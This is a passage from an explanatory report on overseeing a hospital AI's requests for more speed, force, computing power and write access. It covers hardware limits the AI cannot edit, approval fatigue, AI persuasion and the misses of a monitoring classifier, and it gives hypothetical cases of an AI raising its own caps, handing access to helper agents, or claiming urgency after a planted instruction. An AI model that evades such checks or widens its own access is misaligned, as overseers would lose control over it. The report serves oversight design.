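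The force limit depends on whether the person can move away. In quasi-static contact, the machine can clamp a body part against something, while in transient contact the body part can recoil, according to the definitions Certifico reproduces. The clamping limit is 140 newtons for the chest and 130 for the skull and forehead. Limits for transient contact are at least twice as high, but the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF points out that the specification does not allow any impacts to the head or neck.

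To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The highest safe speed is

v = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = (body mass × robot mass) ÷ (body mass + robot mass)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that this assumes the worst case, in which all the energy the collision releases goes into the body part.

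A hospital robot carrying 20 kg has a total mass of 80 kg, so μ is 40 × 80 ÷ 120, or 26.7 kg. With a limit of 280 newtons for a knock to the chest, v is 0.34 m/s for a bare metal front. That is below the present cap, so the hospital must already be relying on padding or sensors. Suppose the robots have a thick bumper that compresses 1 millimetre for every 5 newtons. The combined stiffness of bumper and chest is then about 4.2 newtons per millimetre, and v rises to 0.84 m/s. With the same bumper, the full request of 1.5 m/s with 40 kg would produce about 520 newtons, almost twice the limit.

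A bumper would mostly hit legs, so a real assessment would use the figures for legs as well. The larger problem is that the volunteers in Mainz were healthy. A knock that starts to hurt a fit adult might break the hip of an 85-year-old, so 0.84 m/s is too high for a corridor full of patients. The shape of the front also matters, because ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with any kind of machine, limits the mildest group of impacts to 0.18 joules per square centimetre. A sharp corner can exceed that limit at a speed where a broad bumper would not.

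ISO 13482 comes closer to the hospital's case. The published edition (ISO, 2014) covers three types of personal-care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. Its successor, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft in the approval phase. It also covers service robots in professional use, which would seem to include a machine that delivers linen. However, the successor is not for medical applications, and an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for transporting people. A manufacturer that follows the successor has therefore not shown that its robot can safely lift a patient.

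### How reliable AI-driven robots are

The standards limit what happens when a robot hits someone. How often robots hit people depends partly on the AI, and AI-driven robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into an index, and the best system's relative capability on it rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. The best system still falls short of that success rate on more than half of the tasks, and Playground adds that robots remain slow.

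The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. In the factories, the model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers, while a second model tracked the workflow. The success rate was 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

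Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 could easily have a true failure rate of 15%, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would rule that out. The consequences of a failure also matter. A dropped bracket, for example, wastes a few seconds.

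General-purpose language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

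Success rates varied widely between tasks. Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, work an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In the task most like a hospital delivery, every model walked the robot to its goal each time without disturbing a package. Each model did this only ten times, though, and by the formula for clean records, a failure rate as high as 26% is still reasonably plausible after ten successes.

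A model's performance also depends on how it connects to the machine. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. A hospital that replaces the controller should treat its old reliability figures as out of date, even if the AI is the same.

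None of these figures measures safety around people. Artificial Analysis scores what happens to objects, such as whether a dish rests in the rack or how much water the robot spills. A robot that failed a hundred times by stopping harmlessly would score lower than one that failed once by knocking somebody over. The 96% covers a single task in a factory, where no confused patient could wander into the robot's path. The director would need counts of near misses, measured contact forces and months of records from corridors like the hospital's.

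Google has published results for one safety measure, which is how well models resist harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests to a robot. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% and an earlier robotics model scored 82%, but 凤凰网 notes that the 99.5% is not Gemini Robotics 2.5's score. The measure covers what a robot agrees to do, so it is weak evidence of whether the robot can stop in time.

### Limits outside the AI's reach

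The AI that plans the deliveries is poorly suited to stopping a robot in time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes tests in which a model had to find the moment when something happened, such as a cup becoming full. The model was fast and accurate by the standards of such models, but its average error was 0.96 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.44 metres in that time.

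Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Some safeguards are semantic, meaning that the model judges whether an instruction is dangerous, and others are physical or operational. Stacking them helps only if the holes are in different places. If the AI plans the route, watches for people and sets the speed cap, one error can get past every safeguard.

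The hospital should therefore put these limits in hardware, or in a separate safety controller that the AI has no means of writing to:

- the maximum speed and motor force;
- the scanner and bumper switch that stop the robot, and the emergency button;
- brakes that engage when the power fails;
- a load sensor that keeps an overloaded robot from setting off;
- mechanical stops that limit an arm's reach, and a lock on its tool mount;
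- doors and lifts that don't open for a robot outside its permitted area.

Hospital staff can also physically limit the number of robots in use by keeping the spares switched off in a locked room. Within these limits, the AI can still choose routes, set priorities and ask a robot to go slower. If the speed cap is only a setting that the AI can edit, it doesn't limit the AI, because the AI can raise it.

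Hardware limits are necessary because revoking a robot's permission takes too long to prevent an injury, as it does with a wrong dose. The director needs a minute to revoke it, and in that time a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 90 metres. A collision can be over in less than half a second, the limit ISO/TS 15066 sets for transient contact. In the expected-value rule, a broken hip adds to H, and no later decision can reduce that harm.

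### When too little power is dangerous

A force limit can be unsafe because it is too low. Suppose a machine lifts patients out of bed, and a cautious engineer caps its lifting force at 800 newtons. The machine can hold an 80 kg patient still, which takes about 785 newtons, but starting the patient upwards at even a gentle 0.5 m/s² takes about 825. The lift stalls, or fails halfway when the patient grabs the rail and adds a little more load. A fall of half a metre releases about 390 joules, nearly six times the energy of the empty delivery robot at 1.5 m/s.

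The contact limits can mislead an overseer, because a machine that kept to the 140-newton chest limit in everything it did couldn't lift an adult. It needs a low limit on how hard it may bump into someone and a separate, much higher limit on how much weight it can hold, with some capacity in reserve. It should weigh the patient before lifting and refuse to start if the load is too great. An emergency stop must also lock the lift in place, because cutting the power could drop the patient. For the same reason, a lease on lifting power must not run out during a lift.

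If the AI that directs a patient lift asks for more force because patients are heavier than the designers expected, refusing may be more dangerous than agreeing, since two tired nurses might then have to lift the patient by hand. That argument does not support request (c), because the delivery robots carry linen, meals and medicines rather than patients. But a higher lifting limit could tempt a short-staffed ward to use one to lift a patient. The director should forbid that at any lifting limit, because nobody has designed or tested these robots for it.

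### A risk assessment for a higher limit

Suppose the director asks what it would take to let the robots travel at 0.8 m/s, just under the calculated 0.84, in a basement service corridor closed to the public. The assessment starts by describing the machine, its heaviest load, its route and the people it could meet. Those people are porters and cleaners, so the figures from healthy adults are more reasonable here, though a cleaner may be pregnant or have a bad back.

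The assessor next lists foreseeable accidents. A porter might step out from behind a trolley, or crouch to pick something up and have their head at bumper height. A robot might pin someone against a parked bed. For each case the assessor estimates how likely and how severe the injury is, then looks for a remedy. ISO (2014) lists inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. It makes sense to try them in that order, because a thicker bumper works every time, while a scanner works only if it detects the person and a warning sign only if somebody reads it. The crouching porter has to be protected by a scanner that stops the robot before it reaches them, since no impact to the head is acceptable. Near doors and parked trolleys, the safety controller could limit the robot to 0.5 m/s.

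The integrator then has to test the changed system. StandICT.eu summarises a US technical report which warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of an application. The tests would include:

- stopping distance, empty and with 20 kg, on dry and wet floors and on the ramp;
- whether the scanner detects people far enough ahead, including someone lying on the floor;
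- contact force and pressure at the new speed;
- the bumper switch, the emergency button and the brakes after a power cut;
- whether the load stays on during a hard stop.

COVR (2021), a European project, published a protocol for measuring how hard a robot arm crushes a body part against a fixed object. According to the protocol, the load can have two phases, a brief impact and then a steady squeeze, depending on the robot's speed. Passing the test at 0.5 m/s therefore doesn't show that the arm would pass at 0.8 m/s.

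Several people share responsibility for signing. According to DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, European rules treat a robot on its own as partly completed machinery. It comes with a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity, so the manufacturer's signature doesn't cover the finished system. The integrator should sign for the system at its new speed, and the hospital's safety officer should sign for the corridor and the people in it. The director signs the grant last. The AI can supply trip data, but it shouldn't write the assessment or run the tests its own request depends on.

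### Request (c): a lift instead of more speed

Before paying for any of this, the director checks whether the robots' speed causes the delays. In the pharmacist's sample, no delivery was late because a robot travelled too slowly. The late ones were waiting for corrected orders, lifts or stock.

The robots' trip records support the same conclusion. Suppose an average trip takes 12 minutes, with five spent waiting for lifts, three loading and unloading, and four moving 120 metres at the speed limit. Tripling the speed would save at most 2 minutes 40 seconds. Drafting already cuts the median delay to 1 hour 55 minutes, so the full request would shorten that by little more than 2%. Raising the speed to 0.8 m/s on the 90 metres in the basement would save about a minute.

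More lifting power would help even less. Medicines weigh almost nothing, and the few loads above 20 kg are linen, which a robot can carry in two trips.

The director therefore refuses both increases but offers to let the AI reserve one of the hospital's four lifts for medicine deliveries, for up to three minutes at a time. The lift's own controller cancels the reservation whenever staff call the lift for a patient. This addresses the cause of 40 of the 200 late deliveries in the sample without making any robot faster or stronger.

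If the AI later finds that medicines are waiting because every robot is busy, the director can reconsider 0.8 m/s in the basement, subject to the tests. The limit stays at 0.5 m/s in the corridors that patients use.

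## Who should review a request, and what they should see

The grant the director offered in response to request (a) depends on people paying attention. The invented hospital's AI drafts about 40 changes to medication orders a day, and a pharmacist has to notice the bad ones. The director also has to notice bad requests, and more will follow the first three. Experiments at copying machines, dormitory doors and computer screens suggest that people easily stop paying attention to requests.

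### Empty reasons

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a stranger asked 120 people at a copying machine in a New York university for permission to go first. The stranger had 5 or 20 pages and gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages than the person at the machine. The table shows how many people agreed.

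| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and her co-authors concluded that people grant small favours by habit, as long as the request includes something worded like a reason, and start to think when the favour inconveniences them. Approving a permission prompt takes one click. If the theory is right, an approver who reads "to shorten delays that harm patients" could click without considering whether it is true.

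But the evidence is thin, because the effect of the empty reason is a difference of only five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason added 33 percentage points for small favours, with a standard error of 14. For small and large favours together it added 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. Folkes did not reproduce the result in four similar studies, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People agreed less often when the stranger said "I don't want to wait" than when the stranger said they felt sick, so they were listening to the reason. Folkes's wording differed from that of the original study, and Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, but almost any result would fit that claim.

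Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested the idea with 30 people and a program that recommends food. Empty explanations seemed to earn about as much trust as real ones, but 30 people split into three groups are too few to settle the question. An overseer can conclude little more from the copying machine study than that small requests may get little thought.

### A robot at the door

A request can also look legitimate without giving much of a reason. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small robot, controlled by a hidden operator, outside two locked Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier the university had emailed students about thieves who got in this way.

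When the robot only asked to be let in, 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When it carried a box of cookies with the name of a made-up delivery company and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did. People who refused the plain robot often said that they couldn't tell what it was for. The cookies gave it an apparent purpose, but they didn't show that anyone had authorised it to enter. There was only one trial in which somebody asked whether the robot had an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

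Groups were no safer than individuals, and 10 of the 14 groups that met the plain robot let it in. Booth and her co-authors suggest that people felt reassured by having others with them and kept their doubts to themselves. In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned at the door or in the interview afterwards that the robot might be a bomb. People had still helped the robot in 13 of those trials, perhaps because they expected someone else to deal with it.

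The participants were mostly students, and guarding the door was not their job. A talking robot was a novelty in 2016, and one participant admitted letting it in to get a video. A hospital director reviewing a request form should do better. But the hospital AI's requests arrive through the hospital's own system, from a program everybody knows, with an obvious purpose. They look at least as legitimate as a robot with a box of cookies, and a reviewer needs to ask the question about the access card above all.

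### Arguing with an AI

An AI can also reply to objections, and current systems are very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

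Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 14. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, after which they shifted opinion by 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI by 21.3 pence.

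The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

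These participants were talking to strangers about policies they had no duty to investigate, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A director, by contrast, can stop reading and phone the pharmacy. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that does little to protect a director who signs the grant the same afternoon.

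The hospital can at least remove the advantage the AI gets from making many claims. The AI could submit its case in no more than 200 words, answer follow-up questions in writing, and have no live conversation with whoever decides. It would still be persuasive, since the restricted version matched some of the best debaters in the world, but it would make few enough claims for someone to check them all.

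### Approval fatigue

Most approvals involve no argument, only a busy person accepting a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because if 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The 39% shows that users read plans, but not that they spot danger in them, since they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job differently.

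Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, the program that reviews the agent's actions in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

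Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if people let the agent run longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving. Someone whose own files were at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were equally low throughout.

A survey by researchers outside the company had similar results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Among people who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review,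 compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types less carefully than others did.

These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Heavy users may also hear of more incidents and approve more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The hospital shouldn't expect a training session about AI accidents to fix the problem. But people who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code did tend to review the most sensitive actions more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that this gives people something concrete to check.

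Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action and 14.5 points lower than in the group with the automated reviewer.

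This happened because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt arrived. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. It was a simulation, with no real money or messages at risk, but the result is a warning to any overseer who writes "ask me" beside everything difficult, because a rule saves attention only if it settles the decision in advance.

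Software also should not infer what an overseer wants from a long run of approvals. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. If the hospital's system stopped asking about a type of draft after 50 confirmations in a row, it could gain permanent permission because a tired pharmacist kept confirming drafts one afternoon.

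### A reviewer that doesn't see the explanation

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents' users often have no alternative to constant prompts except an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control. Claude Code's classifier is the best-documented example. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. It also hides the files and web pages that the agent has read, because any planted instructions would be in them.

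The classifier has two stages. A fast one answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before it decides. Anthropic's March article gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 artificial ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
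| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the actions it should catch. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and in tests by Apollo Research its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

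For most of the overeager actions it missed, the classifier misjudged how far the user's consent extended. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. In another case, the user had approved a similar action once before, but not this one. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

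Human reviewers face the same difficulty. Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital writes "sort out bed 12's tablets before lunch", and the AI drafts a cancellation of what looks like a duplicate order. The message clearly covers the delivery, but it might not cover the cancellation. A pharmacist has a great advantage over the classifier here because they can ring the doctor to check.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

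Calling in a person is sensible, but it can pass the hardest cases to the weaker reviewer. In the August experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. That 5% rate was well below their average of 13.6%, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. A person called in after three blocks should see what the user originally asked for, what the agent tried each time and why the classifier objected. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

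### When the AI's reasons should count

A reviewer can judge a single command without the AI's reasons, and so shouldn't see the AI's prose at all. But the director needed those reasons to know what to investigate for request (a), so the reviewer of a large request should treat the AI's prose as a list of things to check. The simplest way to do this is to split the job between two people. One lists the claims in the AI's text and checks each with whoever keeps the relevant records. The other reads the findings and makes the decision. The AI's own text can go at the back of the file, and the person deciding should write down a provisional answer before reading it.

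This arrangement still leaves the AI some influence, because it chooses the subject of the request. Its request was only about late medicines, so nothing in it would have led anyone to count wrong doses. Whoever prepares the file should therefore add questions the request doesn't raise, starting with what the worst thing the new permission could lead to is and who would notice it.

### Dividing the work by stakes

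No hospital could prepare a file for every action, and it would be reckless to let a program decide on write access to medication orders. The invented hospital could divide the work like this:

| What needs a decision | Example | Who decides | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine action that staff can easily undo | Changing the order of linen deliveries | Fixed rules, with spot checks of the log | Nothing beforehand |
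| An unusual action within an existing grant | Moving ten patients' beds at once | A classifier, which calls the ward manager after repeated blocks | The staff's instruction and the proposed action |
| An action that could injure a patient | A changed medication order | A pharmacist | The old and new orders, and the patient's record |
| A new or wider grant | Write access to orders | The director and a second reviewer | A case file |
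| Anything above the ceiling | The AI confirming its own drafts | Nobody, unless the board changes the rule | – |

The classifier should preferably come from a different supplier than the hospital AI, since two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

Fatigue matters most in the pharmacist's row. In the invented month described earlier, 6 of the AI's 1,200 drafts would have caused serious harm if a pharmacist had confirmed them without looking. A pharmacist as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have let five of the six through. Pharmacists should do far better, because they are trained and the patients are their own responsibility. Still, the hospital should check this by measuring how many harmful drafts they catch.

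Based on Anthropic's experiment, the order system could occasionally insert a faulty draft that it will never carry out, even if a pharmacist approves it, and count how many of these drafts the pharmacists stop. The pharmacists should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not when. The system must mark each draft as a test as soon as the pharmacist has answered, so that nobody acts on it by phone.

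The screen's layout can also help the reviewer. If the drafts resemble the pharmacist's earlier sample, about 37 of the 40 a day change only the time. The system can show these as a short list of old and new times beside the ward's dosing schedule. The other three should each have their own page, with the patient's record open. If all 40 appear in identical boxes, the reviewer will probably give the drug change no more thought than a change of time.

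### The case file

For a large request, the case file should contain facts that come from somewhere other than the AI. Suppose that after three months of drafting, the hospital AI asks to raise its limit from 60 drafts a day to 120, "so that no patient's medicine is held up". The file, with invented findings, might look like this:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Finding |
|---|---|---|
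| What does the AI hold now? | Access records | It can draft up to 60 changes a day |
| How often did the limit matter? | Order system log | On 5 days out of 90, when 22 orders had to wait |
| Were patients affected? | Ward dose records | Two doses were more than an hour late |
| What would the increase cost? | Pharmacy rota | Up to one more hour of checking a day |
| How well do pharmacists check drafts? | Inserted test drafts | They stopped 57 of 60 on ordinary days, and 7 of 10 on days with over 50 drafts |
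| Has anyone refused this before? | Register of requests | A ward manager did, last month |
| What would a smaller grant achieve? | The chief pharmacist | Ten extra drafts, released by the duty pharmacist on a busy day, would have covered all five days |

The AI's reason is true, since the limit did delay some medicines. The file also shows that pharmacists may miss more errors on the days when the AI drafts most, which the AI had no reason to mention. The result of seven out of ten comes from a small sample, so the director can't be sure. Even so, preventing two late doses doesn't justify the risk of doubling the limit. The director can approve the ten extra drafts and keep tracking the test results.

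Each finding should include the name of the person who checked it and how they did so. The file should also list what nobody could find out, because a blank in a table is easy to overlook. Two pages are probably enough. A long file would again give reviewers too much to read, this time written by the hospital's own staff.

The ward manager who wants faster deliveries knows the problem well and can give evidence for the file, but shouldn't choose the questions it covers. Neither should the AI or another copy of it. If the hospital uses a different program to collect the records, someone should trace a few of the findings back to their source each time.

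Preparing a file takes hours, and the hospital has to find that time. Suppose the director can spend five hours a month on the AI's requests, enough for 300 prompts at a minute each or five files at an hour each. The director can learn something from a file that changes the answer. To make time for files, the hospital has to settle small matters with rules set to "allow" or "never", which Yan's participants mostly avoided.

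### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, provided the two don't miss the same things. If each independently overlooks one bad request in five, both overlook only one in 25, but if they always overlook the same ones, together they still miss one in five. At the dormitory door, groups of two or more people admitted the robot more often than people on their own did.

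The two reviewers should read the file separately and write down their answers before they talk. They should also have different expertise. For a request about medication orders, the director could choose a pharmacist who understands what a wrong entry can do to a patient, and a security officer who can assess what the AI could reach with its old and new permissions combined. It may help to ask one of them to make the best case for refusing, because that person then can't rely on the other to raise doubts.

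A second reviewer also makes wrongful refusals more common. If each reviewer independently turns down 10% of good requests, and either can block a grant, together they turn down 19%. When they disagree, the director should identify the fact they disagree about and have someone check it, or offer a narrower grant that both accept. For small requests, the extra delay and refusals do more harm than a second review prevents.

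Requiring two signatures can also leave nobody responsible. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. Illumio sells security products, but the advice suits the hospital. The reviewers can advise or object, but only the director should sign the grant.

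## Setting terms, handling emergencies, and refusing

Settings in the invented hospital's order system show what the AI may do, but not why the director allowed it, who should keep watch or when the permission should end. The director therefore puts the whole grant in writing. For the drafting permission, which answers request (a), the terms could read like this:

| Term | Drafting permission |
|---|---|
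| Purpose | To correct faults in medication orders that would otherwise make a delivery late, and nothing else |
| Scope | The AI may draft changes to existing orders due within four hours, up to 60 a day, and may withdraw its own drafts |
| Lease | One month, after which the order system switches the permission off unless the director has signed a renewal |
| Logging | The order system records each draft, the fault it corrects, who first asked for that kind of change and who confirmed it. The AI can't edit the record |
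| Owner | The chief pharmacist, by name, with a named deputy |
| Measure of success | A median delay of two hours or less, with no rise in doses given at the wrong hour |
| Withdrawal | At once if the AI uses another login or tries to confirm a draft. Until someone has rerun the tests if the supplier updates the AI. Until checking improves if pharmacists stop fewer than nine in ten test drafts |
| Passing on | The AI may not share the permission with another agent, or get another agent to draft for it |

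The director signs the permission and is accountable for it, but the chief pharmacist is the better owner because they will notice problems first. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the permission should lapse.

The director should set the conditions for withdrawal before the grant begins, because after a few months the wards will rely on the drafts and everyone will have a reason to explain a breach away. One condition is that pharmacists start missing test drafts, since the grant is then no longer safe, even though the AI may be working as well as ever. The hospital also has to be able to manage without the drafts, so pharmacists could correct the orders by hand on a few days each month.

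The ban on passing access to other agents closes a gap in the other terms. Suppose the AI gives its access to a helper agent that can also send email outside the hospital. The helper may then have all three properties that Meta's rule keeps apart, while the log still shows only the hospital AI's name. The hospital can tie the permission to one program on one machine, so that a copied password won't work elsewhere. A helper that needs access should get its own grant, with its own entry in the log.

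### Opening access only when a task needs it

Under a one-month lease, the AI can still draft changes when no order has a fault. Just-in-time access, the opposite of standing access, avoids this by granting a permission when a task begins and revoking it when the task ends.

Norwegian hospitals use a version of it for patient records. Hystad's thesis on access to those records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), gives an example from the national standard. A surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation, and registers which information the check-up will require. When a different doctor carries out the check-up, the surgeon's decision lets that doctor open the record without permanent access to the records of every patient in the department.

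At the invented hospital, the order system could open one order for drafting when its own check finds an outdated time, and close it once a pharmacist has answered. Suppose 100 orders fall within the four-hour window at any moment. Standing access exposes 100 orders for all 1,440 minutes of the day, or 144,000 order-minutes. Forty ten-minute drafts a day expose only 400 order-minutes, less than 0.3% as much. If an attacker's planted instruction reaches the AI at a random moment, usually no order will be open.

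Most of this protection disappears if the AI reports the fault that activates the order, because the planted instruction can include a command to report one. The trigger therefore has to come from a source other than the AI.

Just-in-time access can also be too much trouble for the people who use it. Hystad reports that Sørlandet hospital trust introduced the Norwegian scheme in 2012. The software couldn't follow every course of treatment, and staff complained that they had to keep overriding it. The trust then gave them wider access than it had wanted. A two-second delay isn't a problem for an AI, but pharmacists will complain if the system keeps closing orders while they are reading them.

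### Renewal

A temporary grant of access that renews automatically is in effect open-ended. Before each renewal, the owner should have to show what the grant has achieved since the last decision.

American law has such a rule for surveillance of particular people. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government must file a separate application for each renewal, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must find that the application meets the legal requirements. For electronic surveillance or a physical search of an American, the renewal application must also summarise the intelligence the earlier orders produced. The same judge generally hears every extension, which makes it harder to present an old argument as a new one.

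A median delay of under two hours would not be enough to show that the drafting permission is working, because the director also let the AI reserve a lift for medicines (request (c)), which may account for some of the improvement. To separate the two effects, the hospital can pick at random the days on which pharmacists correct orders by hand. If deliveries are just as fast on those days, the drafts are adding little and the permission can end.

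Renewals take time, and a director who has to sign one every month may stop reading them. After a month with good evidence, the next lease could last three months, as long as an update to the AI still suspends it.

### A staged test for request (b)

The director was prepared to answer request (b) by offering four times the present computing allowance. That figure came from rerunning old bed assignments, which can't show how staff would act on a better schedule. The director can find that out with a live test, run in stages so that the AI never has more computing power than the evidence supports.

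Each morning the hospital picks one of two allowances at random for the hours between seven and ten, then compares the average wait for a bed. The smaller the expected gain, the more mornings it takes to tell the gain from chance. If the average wait varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ minutes, and the expected gain is g minutes, a gain of that size will be twice its standard error after

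n = 8σ² ÷ g² mornings on each allowance

Suppose σ is 20 minutes and the gains match those in the rerun.

| Comparison | Expected gain | Mornings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit with 2 | 15 minutes | 28 |
| 2 units with 4 | 8 minutes | 100 |
| 4 units with 10 | 3 minutes | 711 |

The first stage takes four weeks. If two units help, the director can start the second stage. The director may reasonably stop that stage early, since the hospital can take extra computing back in a minute and loses little by being wrong. Showing that ten units are better than four would take almost two years, so the AI can't expect to get its full request this way. At any stage, the test ends if the extra units run anything except the bed-assignment program.

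### "People will be harmed unless I have this now"

Tests and renewals take weeks, but some requests come with urgent deadlines. Suppose the hospital AI reports at two in the morning that a patient will miss an antibiotic unless the AI immediately gets write access to medication orders.

This may be true, and if it is, waiting for a case file would be wrong. But an attacker would also want the AI to claim urgency, because people in a hurry check less. An overseer can meet the deadline without trusting the claim by separating the urgent action from the permission. The patient needs one order changed, which the on-call pharmacist can do in a few minutes without giving the AI new access. Write access would also cover every other patient and would remain open after the antibiotic arrived.

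The overseer should therefore ask which patient is at risk, which order is wrong, when the harm would begin and who else could act before then. Ward staff can check the answers against the patient's chart in about a minute. If the AI can't name a patient or an order, granting the request wouldn't yet help anyone act faster.

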